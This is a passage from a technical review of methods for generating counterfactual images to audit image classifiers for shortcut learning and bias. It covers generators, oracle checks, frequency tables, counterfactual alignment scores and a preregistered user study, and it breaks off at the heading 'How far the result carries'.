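Automatic checks of the generator may miss the problem. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) propose using an oracle classifier to read the attributes of the edited image, but they warn that it may also have learned a shortcut. An oracle trained on the same digits might classify a green three as an eight. Another of their tests applies an edit that should change nothing several times and measures how far the image drifts from the original. An entangled generator could pass that test by reproducing a red three perfectly and still be unable to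 make it green.

### Separate mechanisms for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger's remedy, the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN), divides the drawing among three networks. One draws a mask *m* that gives the object's shape, one draws a foreground *f* with its colour or texture, and one draws a background *b*. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

*x* = *m* · *f* + (1 − *m*) · *b*.

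Where the mask is 1, the picture shows the foreground, and where it is 0, the picture shows the background.

During training, all three networks receive the same label. To make a counterfactual image, the user gives them different labels. If zeros are red and fours are green, giving "zero" to the shape network and "four" to the foreground network should produce a green zero. Since the label selects the colour, the user can choose only among colours that some digit had in training.

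The formula alone doesn't stop the foreground network from drawing a whole digit. For the digits, Sauer and Geiger added a layer that cuts the foreground into patches and shuffles them, which destroys any shape. For photographs, they started all three networks from BigGAN, a large pretrained generator, and gave each its own training objective. They trained the foreground network to match a grid of small patches from the object, and the background network to produce pictures in which a separate object-finding network detects nothing.

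When Sauer and Geiger left out the texture objective, the CGN's images reached an Inception score of 198.4, compared with 130.2 for the complete CGN and 202.9 for BigGAN. (This score rewards images that are varied and easy to recognise.) But the mask then covered about 90% of the image, so the foreground network was drawing nearly everything by itself. A developer who chose the version with the higher score would have chosen one that didn't separate the attributes.

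The CGN depends on strong assumptions. Its designers have to know in advance that shape, texture and background are the relevant parts, and each picture needs one main object that stands out clearly from its background. Sauer and Geiger note that medical images often lack a clear division between object and background. Even in ordinary photographs, the separation can fail when the object is small. For example, the texture for a bird high in the sky still contained a lot of sky.

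On the coloured digits, the separation seems to have worked. A classifier trained only on the biased digits scored 35.9% on randomly coloured ones. Adding images from an ordinary GAN to the training data raised this to 40.7%, and adding CGN images raised it to 95.1%. This is indirect but strong evidence that the CGN produced new combinations of shape and colour.

### More correlations, and stronger ones

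*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used a harder set of digits, in which colour and digit had a correlation of 0.95, all digits from 0 to 4 were thin, and all digits from 5 to 9 were thick. A classifier trained on these digits scored 46.4% on test digits without the correlations. Adding CGN images to the training data lowered the score to 42.2%, possibly in part because the CGN has no separate mechanism for thickness. Adding images from a conditional GAN instead lowered it to 41.9%, and samples from that GAN showed that it had not separated digit from colour.

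Reddy and colleagues state that counterfactual images become harder to generate as the attributes become more closely linked. They measure the link as twice the mutual information, which is how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. For colour and digit, the measure was 0.07 at a correlation of 0.1, 1.24 at 0.5 and 4.04 at 0.95. With ten equally common digits, the measure can't exceed 2 ln 10, or about 4.61.

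However, their main digit experiments all use correlations of about 0.95, so they don't show how quickly the images get worse. A strong correlation doesn't always ruin a generator, as Goyal and colleagues' decoded pairs remained accurate even on their most biased bars. That generator received the colour as a separate input, and a few exceptions to the correlation may have been enough for it to learn what the input controlled.

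Reddy and colleagues' method, CONIC, uses such exceptions. If sevens are nearly always red, it collects the few red digits that are not sevens and trains a GAN to turn them into red sevens. During training, two additional networks penalise the GAN if the digit stays the same or the colour changes. CONIC then applies the trained GAN to digits of other colours, which should produce sevens that are not red.

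Adding CONIC's images raised the classifier's score to 65.6%, and to 92.4% on a version of the dataset in which the backgrounds were also coloured. CONIC can only learn from a dataset that has labels for both attributes and includes exceptions to the usual pairing, such as red digits that aren't sevens.

### Classifier, generator or search?

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that most counterfactual methods use one black box to explain another. A change in the image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or an artefact of the search. If a red three becomes a green eight, the image alone doesn't show which of these caused the colour change.

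The classifier also influences the result. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) replaced only the classifier's last layer, keeping the input representation and search procedure fixed. The counterfactuals changed although accuracy stayed about the same, so the difference in this comparison must have come from the classifier. But the outcome depended on both how close the decision boundary was and how much real data lay nearby. Failing to find a good counterfactual may therefore mean only that the dataset has few similar images, as would be the case for a green three.

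Kelly and colleagues show that a generator can strongly shape the result. They used a GAN to alter brain scans and photographs of skin lesions until the classifier's answer changed from healthy to diseased. The altered images were much more alike than the originals, and they conclude that the GAN had learned to make nearly the same change to every image. They add that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed, in which case the similarity would partly reflect a real bias. Comparing the altered images with the originals can't distinguish between these two explanations.

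Researchers also disagree about what these images are for. Kelly and colleagues put faithfulness to the classifier before realism. For an audit, they want an image close to the original that the classifier labels as diseased, even if it doesn't look like disease to a doctor. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats it as a weakness when edits follow the classifier's shortcuts instead of realistic differences between healthy and diseased tissue. That is a weakness if the goal is to show what a disease looks like, but a bias audit is meant to find those shortcuts.

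Requiring realistic images can hinder the search for bias in a dataset. Critic networks and realism scores usually compare an image with the existing data. If those data contain no green threes, a green three counts as unrealistic, even though it would best expose a classifier's reliance on colour. Dropping the realism requirement entirely would allow adversarial noise, but an audit needs only a change that people can see and name, which is a lower standard than a convincing photograph.

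### Giving the generator better data

A generator trained on randomly coloured digits could draw a green three because its training data would include some. For photographs, the closest equivalent is a large text-to-image model, whose training pictures cover many more combinations of attributes. But when He and Gori tried two such models on brain scans, they found that edits by FLUX can drift away from what real scans look like, while SDXL, which they had fine-tuned for the task, may alter tissue unrelated to the tumour. A model fine-tuned on a biased dataset may also learn the correlation that the auditor wanted to avoid.

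Another option is to resample the existing training images so that the attributes become independent, as Monteiro and colleagues do. If half of all digits are red but 95% of threes are, each green three has to appear 19 times as often as each red one. A few green threes then have to represent all green threes, and if the data contains none, resampling can't work.

*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (Dance, Orbanz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a transformation of the images instead. Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA than in the dataset as a whole, so the method edits pictures of women until their hair colour has the same distribution as in the full dataset. This too requires a label for hair colour, and every combination of attributes has to be possible. Dance and colleagues also stress that the method corrects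 the overall mix of pictures, and that an edited picture is not the counterfactual of the photograph it came from.

Neither form of rebalancing helps with a shortcut that nobody suspects, because nobody will have recorded the attribute.

### Using the classifier's own features

In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues argue that a separate encoder and generator don't follow the classifier's actual decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier itself as the encoder. It moves the image's features straight across the boundary between two classes to the mirror-image point on the other side, following the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Both classes are equally likely halfway along the path, and their probabilities have swapped by the end.

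This resembles the step along the weight vector in an invertible network, but an ordinary classifier can't be run backwards, so a decoder has to learn to turn the features into a picture. Training rewards the decoder for pictures that get the same probabilities from the classifier as the features do.

The decoder is still a second model, and it has to supply whatever the classifier's features leave out. High-resolution images decoded from the features alone were blurry, so Chowdhury and colleagues added connections that carry detail over from earlier layers of the classifier. A shape-only classifier's features might also leave out colour, and a decoder trained on the biased digits might then make every eight green, which would be another false alarm. The added connections could preserve the red, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not test the method on the coloured digits.

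Images from just past the boundary could also be adversarial. Chowdhury and colleagues show four such images of clothes and blood cells, and judge three of them to be adversarial. Yet when they blurred the images from these datasets to destroy any faint noise, the classifier still gave the requested answer 99% of the time, so passing the blur test doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. Moving further from the boundary produced clearer changes, but also more of them. So far, the method has been demonstrated only on ResNet classifiers.

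### Taking pixels from real images

A generator is unnecessary if the dataset contains every combination of attributes, but no collection of natural photographs does. Parafita and Vitrià used a complete dataset of 480,000 computer-made pictures of simple objects, and looked up each counterfactual image instead of generating it.

A more practical method copies regions from a real image of the requested class until the classifier's answer changes. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) notes that this works with many classifiers and needs no extra training, but that trying every replacement is slow. Copying also doesn't remove entanglement. A piece of a green eight brings both its colour and its strokes into the red three, so the viewer still can't tell which changed the answer.

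Kelly and colleagues copy pixel values but not their arrangement. For a scan classified as healthy, their program finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. A separate tool has already found a small set of pixels in that second scan that is enough for the classifier to label it diseased when the rest is covered. The program shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the first scan towards the values of those pixels, step by step. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

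The better version of the method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while keeping the altered images close to the originals. When Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes to the skin images, the GAN, a diffusion model and simple pasting all changed the answer more often. In some of their examples, pasting replaced the entire lesion.

The images contain no generated features, but the method can use only values from its reference scans. Because it discards their arrangement, it would probably have difficulty revealing a shortcut such as a view down a railway track. Removing the generator also doesn't rule out adversarial changes. Bender and Morik tested for such changes by checking whether edits also changed the predictions of a second, similar classifier. Kelly and colleagues don't report whether their edits do.

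### Leaving out the classifier

He and Gori make the edits without consulting any classifier. Their method takes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and divides each image's latent code into a part common to both sets and a part specific to one. Swapping the specific parts adds or removes a tumour in about 0.25 seconds. To keep the two parts separate, a second network predicts from the common part which set an image came from, and training adjusts the codes until those predictions fail.

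The separation was good but incomplete. A simple classifier could still identify the set from the common part 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A tumour classifier not used in the editing changed its answer for 95.3% of the scans with an added tumour and 91.4% of those with a tumour removed. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data don't determine a unique division into common and specific parts.

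The red threes and green eights differ in both colour and shape, so the method would swap both. It would turn a red three into a green eight whether the auditor was studying the shape-only classifier or the colour-only one. The pictures would show how the two sets differ, but not whether either classifier relies on those differences. They could still suggest that colour is worth testing, but the test would need a green three.

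## Turning many counterfactual images into a finding

Even a counterfactual image without artefacts shows how the classifier treats only one input, and someone may have picked it because it looked striking. In a set of a thousand edited faces, almost any change will appear in a few.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* shows two portraits edited to lower the same classifier's score for "pointy nose". A separate classifier's score for rosy cheeks fell in both portraits, but the score for smiling fell in only one. Someone who saw only that portrait might report that the nose classifier relies on smiles.

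Browsing the images is still a good way to form a hypothesis. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports that, judging from its images, a smile classifier seemed to respond to high cheekbones and red cheeks. The paper then tests faces with high cheekbones and no smile, and finds that the classifier could mistake them for smiling. This shows that the mistake can happen, but finding out how common it is requires counting.

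A few images can also fail to reveal a bias. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a smile classifier that compares each image's latent code with an average code, or prototype, for each class. Edits of individual photographs showed no gender bias, but the prototypes looked female when decoded. They see this as a sign of a possible bias or an imbalance in the data. The evidence that the classifier is biased is thin, since its accuracy was similar for men (89.9% ± 1.4 points) and women (91.1%). Also, if both prototypes look female, gender has little effect on which one an image matches better.

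### Counting the edits that change the answer

The most direct summary is a count. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use a segmentation method to divide each image into labelled regions, such as "rock" or "tree". A program edits one region at a time, runs the classifier again and records whether the answer changed. For a region label *l*, the count is

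CoF(*l*) = Σₓ Σⱼ **1**[ label(*S*ₓⱼ) = *l* and *g*(*i*ₓ, *S*ₓⱼ) ≠ *c*ₓ ],

where *i*ₓ is an image, *S*ₓⱼ is its *j*-th region, *c*ₓ is the classifier's original answer and *g* is its answer after the edit. The bracket is worth 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The causal concept effect averages changes in the score, whereas this formula counts only changed answers.

Hinns and Martens first tried this on MNIST digits with a different background colour for each class. A simple network reached nearly 100% accuracy on training and test images. The program treated the most common colour in each image as the background and replaced it with the next class's colour. The table gives a frequency of 100% for every class.

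Each of these images has only one region, so that region would account for 100% of the changed answers even if the answer changed for only one image. The percentage is informative only as a share of images, which seems to be what Hinns and Martens mean, since they call the shortcut ever-present. If the colour were in the digit's strokes instead, the choice of edit would matter more, because erasing the digit would remove both its shape and its colour, while a colour shift would change only the colour.

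They also trained a network to recognise six actions in photographs. It scored 99.43% on the training set, where climbers are always on rock walls, and 21.41% on a test set with different surroundings. When they blurred regions of the training pictures of climbers, blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the changed answers and blurring trees for 11.7%. These figures don't show how often blurring rock changed the answer. Rock also fills much of a typical climbing picture, so blurring it destroys more of the image than blurring a tree does.

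The percentages can be based on small numbers. For one of the other actions, the most frequent region accounted for only two changed answers. Blurring may also have been the wrong edit for some shortcuts. As Hinns and Martens point out, blurring may have little effect on still water, so a network that relied on water could pass this test.

A diffusion model replaced the water with grass in ImageNet pictures of rowing boats. A standard ResNet-50's prediction changed for 68.8% of the regions labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". Some of these changes may be artefacts. In one picture, the diffusion model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text on top of the grass. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so even a small loss of confidence can change the prediction.

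### The same shortcut in first place or seventh

Hinns and Martens tested whether the tables would reveal a rare planted bias. They trained a network on pictures of horses and zebras after watermarking 10% of the horse pictures, about 5% of the whole training set. The network was about 95% accurate.

The watermark ranked seventh when changed answers were counted as a share of all images. Removing it changed the classifier's answer in 1.2% of images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees, which ranked first, and 4.6% for blurring grass. But trees and grass appear in most of the images. When changed answers were counted as a share of the detected regions of each type, the watermark ranked first at 24.5% and trees fell to fifth at 16.3%.

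Someone who didn't know about the watermarks would have found it hard to single them out even in the second table. Banners, which nobody had planted, came next with 23.8%, followed by rock with 21.7%. The order may also partly reflect the strength of the edits, since a diffusion model filled in the watermarks while the program only blurred most other regions.

In a variant with watermarks spread evenly over the four corners, the bottom left corner accounted for 29.6% of the changed answers, the top left for 25.9% and each right-hand corner for 22.2%. Hinns and Martens see a slight skew to the left that deserves further analysis. These percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 changes out of 27, so the left corners may have had just three more changes than the right.

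Removing a watermark tests only whether it is necessary for the classification. A network that recognises a horse from either its body or a watermark will usually still classify the image as a horse without the watermark. Adding the watermark to an image of a zebra would test whether it is sufficient to change the classification. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) score necessity and sufficiency separately for face classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*.

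### Asking other classifiers what changed

Changes in age or expression are hard to count in a frequency table because they don't correspond to a distinct region of the image. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* uses other classifiers to detect such changes. If an edit made to lower one classifier's score also changes another's, the two classifiers probably respond to some of the same features.

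The method encodes an image as *z*₀ and moves the code in the direction that lowers the score of the classifier under test, *f*_b:

*z*_λ = *z*₀ − *λ* ∂*f*_b(*D*(*z*₀))/∂*z*,

where *D* is the decoder. It increases *λ* until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. It then shows the decoded images to a second classifier, *f*₁, and calculates

relative change = [ *f*₁(*D*(*z*_λ)) − *f*₁(*D*(*z*₀)) ] / [ *f*_b(*D*(*z*_λ)) − *f*_b(*D*(*z*₀)) ].

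If the first classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second's from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.5. A value of 0 means the second score didn't change, and a negative value means it changed in the opposite direction. The researchers chose this measure over a correlation because a correlation can be high even when the second score barely changes.

In tests of the method on classifiers for 40 facial attributes, removing smiles from a set of test images lowered the high-cheekbones score almost as much as the smile score, with a relative change of 0.90. Edits that lowered the high-cheekbones score barely affected the smile score, with a relative change of 0.04. This is probably because smiling lifts the cheeks, but cheeks can change without a smile.

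The results also differed from the correlations in the data. Big noses are strongly linked with men in the labels, but edits made to lower the big-nose score left the "male" score unchanged. Pointy noses and smiles are only weakly linked in the labels, but their relative change was 0.29. The "male" score may have stayed the same partly because the gender classifier is so confident that small changes hardly move its output.

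These face classifiers also share all their layers except the last. If the shared layers mix smiles with pointy noses, every classifier built on them may do the same. The paper gives the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both produce lower scores when an image contains a beach. Moving a cow to a beach would then make the two appear aligned, although nothing about chickens had changed. The researchers suggest using several classifiers for each concept, trained on different data.

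### Alignment with a planted bias

To test the method, the researchers built a classifier with a known bias by adding 0.3 times the arched-eyebrows score to the smile score. On one photograph, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The eyebrows also changed visibly in the edited image.

The method found the bias, but the relative change of 0.97 measures how far the second attribute moved, not how much it contributed to the first classifier's answer. If the combined score fell by 1 point, the eyebrow score fell by 0.97, which contributed 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.29 points of the drop. The smile contributed the other 0.71.

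The result also depends on how the images are made. When the researchers searched for a counterfactual by changing the pixels of the same photograph directly, small swirls appeared on the face. The swirls lowered the smile score without affecting the eyebrow score, so the planted bias didn't show up.

A larger test used the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background correlates with whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers compared a standard classifier with two trained to be less biased. One was trained with GroupDRO, which minimises the error on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, and the other with Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that a first round of training got wrong. In the table, AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random waterbird above a random landbird, measured on images where the usual link between bird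 and background is reversed.

| Waterbird classifier | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The ranking by relative change matches the ranking by AUC and correctly shows that Just Train Twice made this classifier worse, but it covers only three models. The remaining 0.25 for GroupDRO is hard to interpret because the researchers trained the water and land classifiers on the same dataset, and those classifiers may respond partly to the birds.

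The size of the score isn't comparable between experiments either. For one blond-hair classifier, the relative change with "male" was only −0.081, yet its AUC was 0.77. FLAC, a bias-reducing method, brought these to −0.039 and 0.93. In a separate experiment, a standard blond-hair classifier had a relative change of −0.052 and an AUC of 0.91. The researchers say that models from different training set-ups should not be compared.

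They also used relative change to correct classifiers. They took 12 face classifiers whose scores were linked to big noses and added a multiple of the big-nose score to each, adjusting the multiple until the relative change approached zero. This considerably reduced the measured bias in 10 of the 12 classifiers on images not used for the adjustment. For the smiling classifier, it fell from 0.25 to −0.01. The attractiveness classifier was one of the two exceptions, possibly because it uses features that overlap with those for big noses.

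This is weaker evidence than the Waterbirds result because the procedure directly minimises the score used to measure its success. It shows that the correction carries over to new faces, but not that the corrected classifiers make fewer mistakes.

### Smile classifiers with and without a gender bias

If the suspected attribute is known, an oracle classifier can count how often the edits change it. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, used this check to compare two smile classifiers, one trained on CelebA images in which only men smiled and the other on images balanced by gender.

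The method generates a series of images that gradually raise or lower the classifier's score. It divides the range of scores into equal bins, and a conditional GAN redraws the face for the bin the user requests. Training penalises the GAN if the images look unrealistic, if the classifier's score doesn't match the requested bin, or if reversing the edit fails to restore the original face.

Singla and colleagues then used a gender classifier as the oracle. Their confounding score is the share of edited images for which the oracle predicts a different gender from that of the original photograph. For the biased classifier, the score was 0.12 when they requested a smile and 0.35 when they requested no smile, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the balanced classifier.

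Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with their own method, DiVE, and with the simpler search xGEM+. They also calculated what they call the ground truth, which is the difference between each classifier's accuracy on men and on women, separately for smiling and unsmiling faces.

| Classifier and requested answer | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap ("ground truth") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
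| Biased, smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Balanced, smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Balanced, not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

All three methods greatly understate the gap for the biased classifier and overstate it for the balanced one. A user who took 0.12 as the size of the bias would put it at less than a sixth of the accuracy gap.

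Singla and colleagues' GAN learned from the same data as the classifier, so it may have changed gender along with the smile even if the classifier did not use gender. DiVE's generator did not learn from the biased data, yet DiVE also gave much higher scores for the biased classifier, which suggests that the generator's training data did not cause the whole difference.

### A ranking, but not a size

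The scores are low partly because a search may stop before gender changes. Suppose a classifier computes 0.4 × smile + 0.6 × gender and predicts "smiling" if the result is positive. Smile runs from −1 (none) to 1 (clear), and gender from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The classifier therefore labels every clearly male face smiling and every clearly female face unsmiling, so the accuracy gap is 1, the largest possible.

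An unsmiling woman scores −1. The shortest change that brings her score to zero moves gender to 0.15, which an oracle would read as male. A smiling woman scores −0.2. Her smile is already at its maximum, so only gender can change, but moving it to −0.67 is enough, and she still looks female. If half the women smile, the confounding score is 0.5, even though the classifier's answers depend entirely on gender.

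The confounding score and the accuracy gap measure different things, and neither quite measures reliance as defined earlier. The accuracy gap compares different people, who may differ in more than gender. The confounding score records only whether an edit crossed the oracle's boundary between male and female, so it misses smaller changes.

The scores are more useful as a ranking. Each method gave the biased classifier a higher score than the balanced one for both requests. But the ranking can fail when the scores come from different methods or requests. Progressive Exaggeration gave the biased classifier 0.12, which is lower than the 0.13 and 0.15 that xGEM+ gave the balanced one. The biased classifier's accuracy gap was larger for smiling faces, yet all three methods gave it a lower score when the request was a smile.

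A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better method either. Singla and colleagues preferred methods that scored high on the biased classifier and low on the balanced one. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a biased dataset doesn't guarantee a fully biased classifier, so a high score could be an overestimate. When the requested change was a smile, xGEM+'s score on the biased classifier came closest to the accuracy gap, but the method often failed to preserve the person's identity, so some of its gender changes may be failures to redraw the same face.

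Counting how many edited faces look male is even less reliable. When Rodríguez and colleagues used DiVE to edit faces so that the biased classifier would predict a smile, 89% of the edited faces were male. But only 22% had changed gender, so at least 67% were already male before the edit.

Without a balanced classifier for comparison, a score of 0.12 could mean a strong bias or none. Training such a classifier and testing it with the same generator, search and request would help, but this requires suitable data with gender labels.

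### Errors in the oracle

The oracle can also misread images. If a share *p* of them really changed gender and the oracle is wrong at random in a share *e* of cases, it reports

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If no image changed gender, an oracle that is wrong 7% of the time would give a score of 0.07. Small oracle errors could therefore explain some of the scores for the balanced classifier, but not the low scores for the biased one. If 75% of the images had really changed gender, even an oracle that labeled images at random would give a score of 0.50. The biased classifier's scores were lower, so the edits must have changed gender in fewer than 75% of the images.

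An oracle's errors may also follow a pattern. If the oracle has learned that women smile more than men, adding a smile to a man's face could make it classify him as female when nothing else has changed. Rodríguez and colleagues used an oracle built on VGGFace2, a separate and much larger set of faces, so it was less likely to share the classifier's biases. It identified gender perfectly on ordinary photographs, but it may still make errors on edited ones.

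For facial attributes in general, this oracle agreed only weakly with people. Twenty people judged whether edited images showed the attribute the classifier was meant to detect, and their answers correlated with the oracle's at 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method that made the images. This casts some doubt on DiVE's lead over the other methods. People counted 38.4% of xGEM+'s images and 41.9% of the best DiVE version's as non-trivial. That gap is much smaller than the one the oracle found for the classifier of young faces, though the people judged different images covering many attributes.

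Oracles remain standard in recent work. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check edits that change the direction from which an X-ray was taken. With the paper's own generator, the oracle for direction confirmed 99.6% of the edits. But the oracle for fluid around the lungs agreed with the original label in only 72.6% of the images, although the edit should not have affected the fluid. For three other generators, agreement was between 70.6% and 76.2%. All four generators may damage the signs of fluid, but such similar results could also mean that the oracle is poor at recognising them.

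Xing and colleagues report that their images can reveal shortcut learning in a medical classifier. But if the shortcut involved fluid, a small effect would be hard to see because the oracle disagrees with the labels so often.

Other recent work plants biases but measures something else. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) links blond hair with women in CelebA, and cancer with one hospital in a set of tissue images. One of its scores, the non-adversarial flip rate, uses a second classifier to help exclude invisible noise, as Bender and Morik did. The score doesn't record which attribute changed, so a method could score high by changing only the hair, without revealing that the classifier relies on gender.

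## Whether people who look at counterfactual images find the bias

An oracle classifier can count changes only in attributes it has been trained to recognise, so a person has to spot any unsuspected shortcut in the counterfactual images. People can also look for bias without these images, by comparing ordinary pictures with the classifier's answers. Twitter's users did roughly this when they discovered that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) mention that case in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision* and test whether counterfactual images help people find a bias any better than such a comparison does. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data.

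### Peeky and Stretchy

The participants needed a task they could learn in minutes and knew nothing about beforehand, so the researchers used Two4Two, a program that draws two imaginary animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, so a network can improve its accuracy by using other cues.

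The researchers planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. In the narrow overlap between the classes, where the legs don't tell them apart, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps to identify the class. Away from the overlap, the colours gradually become evenly spread. Clear Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape is random in the middle range, so it adds nothing to what the legs already show. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

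Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute, keep everything else fixed and measure the classifier's reliance directly.

| Attribute changed | Answers flipped | Median change in score | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
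| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the share of the variation in the score change that a linear relationship with the attribute explains. Rounder blocks tended to push the score in one direction, while changes to the background or posture pushed it either way at random. The study therefore counts legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. The distinction between shape and posture would be hard to defend by effect size alone, because changing the shape flipped hardly more answers than bending the body did.

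### Three views of one classifier

All participants judged the same classifier, an invertible network with 96.7% accuracy, and all saw 50 images. They differed in what the images showed.

One group saw a grid of ordinary pictures, sorted by the classifier's score into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw the same layout, but each row showed one animal that the network had altered by stepping along its weight vector, so the score changed from column to column. The third group saw concepts, which are patterns an algorithm had found in the network's activations. Five example pictures illustrated each concept, with the matching regions highlighted.

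The participants were online workers with an academic degree. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, with a written reason for each. A preliminary study with the plain grid had confirmed that the task was hard enough. Of its 43 usable participants, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, reported in *Two4Two* (2021), 43% recognised that colour mattered when given a simple display of examples.

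In the main study, the researchers automatically excluded 145 people for reasons such as failing a comprehension test twice or skipping a video, and replaced them until 240 had finished. Two annotators then read the written answers and removed another 48 people who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task.

| What people saw | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
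|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Plain grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Random answers would score 50%, and marking everything as relevant would score 60%.

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactual images would work better than the plain grid. The difference was 3.7 percentage points, less than a fifth of one question, and was not significant (p = 0.44). Participants in the preliminary study scored 73.4% with a plain grid, so two groups using that grid differed by twice that difference.

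The exclusions may also have made the counterfactual images seem more helpful than they were. The annotators removed 18 of the 80 people who saw them, but only 9 of the 80 who saw the plain grid. If the removed people had scored 50%, including them would have made the averages 76.7% for counterfactual images and 77.3% for the grid. The higher number of removals could mean that the counterfactual images were harder to understand.

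The totals were similar, but the results differed between attributes. Counterfactual images helped people recognise the role of the legs and colour, but made them worse at ruling out the background. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because they were not preregistered and, after correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.033 for both colour and background.

The gain on colour makes sense because neighbouring animals in the plain grid differ in every attribute at once, and their colour is informative only when their legs are ambiguous. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changes colour as the score rises. People who saw these rows also called attributes relevant more often, 65% of the time compared with 54% for the grid. But they didn't do so more often for shape or posture, so a general tendency to answer "relevant" doesn't explain the gain.

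Participants who were shown concepts did worse than guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Like a heatmap, the highlighting couldn't separate colour from shape.

### A slight change in the background

The written answers explain most of the background errors. In the group that saw counterfactual images, 29 people wrote that the background didn't change and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed that it did change, of whom nine thought the change too small to matter and 12 took it as evidence that the classifier used the background. Those 12 account for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers.

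The changes they saw were real. To measure them, the researchers trained a separate observer network on unbiased pictures to estimate each attribute's value. Along an average row, leg position changed by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. The background change was about a tenth of the colour change, but some people still noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion.

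Even an invertible network, which needs no separate generator, made off-target changes that misled people. A generator trained separately from the classifier could easily do the same.

The observer's figures also show that how much an attribute visibly changes is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on it. Shape changed almost as much as leg position, but changing shape alone flipped only 3.9% of the classifier's answers, while changing the legs flipped 41.7%. This is probably because shape and leg position go together in most of the training pictures, so the step along the weight vector changed both. Someone ranking the attributes by how much they changed would wrongly put shape above colour. Participants could only answer "relevant" or "irrelevant", so the study would not have detected this mistake.

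### Blue animals of both kinds

People who saw the plain grid missed colour more often than any other attribute. Their reasoning suggests this was because some expected every image to fit a rule. One participant saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way failed to find the colour bias, whichever images they saw. Others argued that a Peeky was only more likely to be blue, and they coped better with the exceptions.

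The strict rule would work on a dataset in which every three is red and every seven is green. It fails when a colour is more common in one class but not exclusive to it, as in most real datasets. Counterfactual images don't solve this, because a viewer can still dismiss an attribute that changes in eight rows out of ten. Averages such as the causal concept effect allow for exceptions, but they cover only the attributes that someone has decided to measure.

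People who find the bias may still accept the model. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the team asked about individual attributes instead.

### How far the result carries

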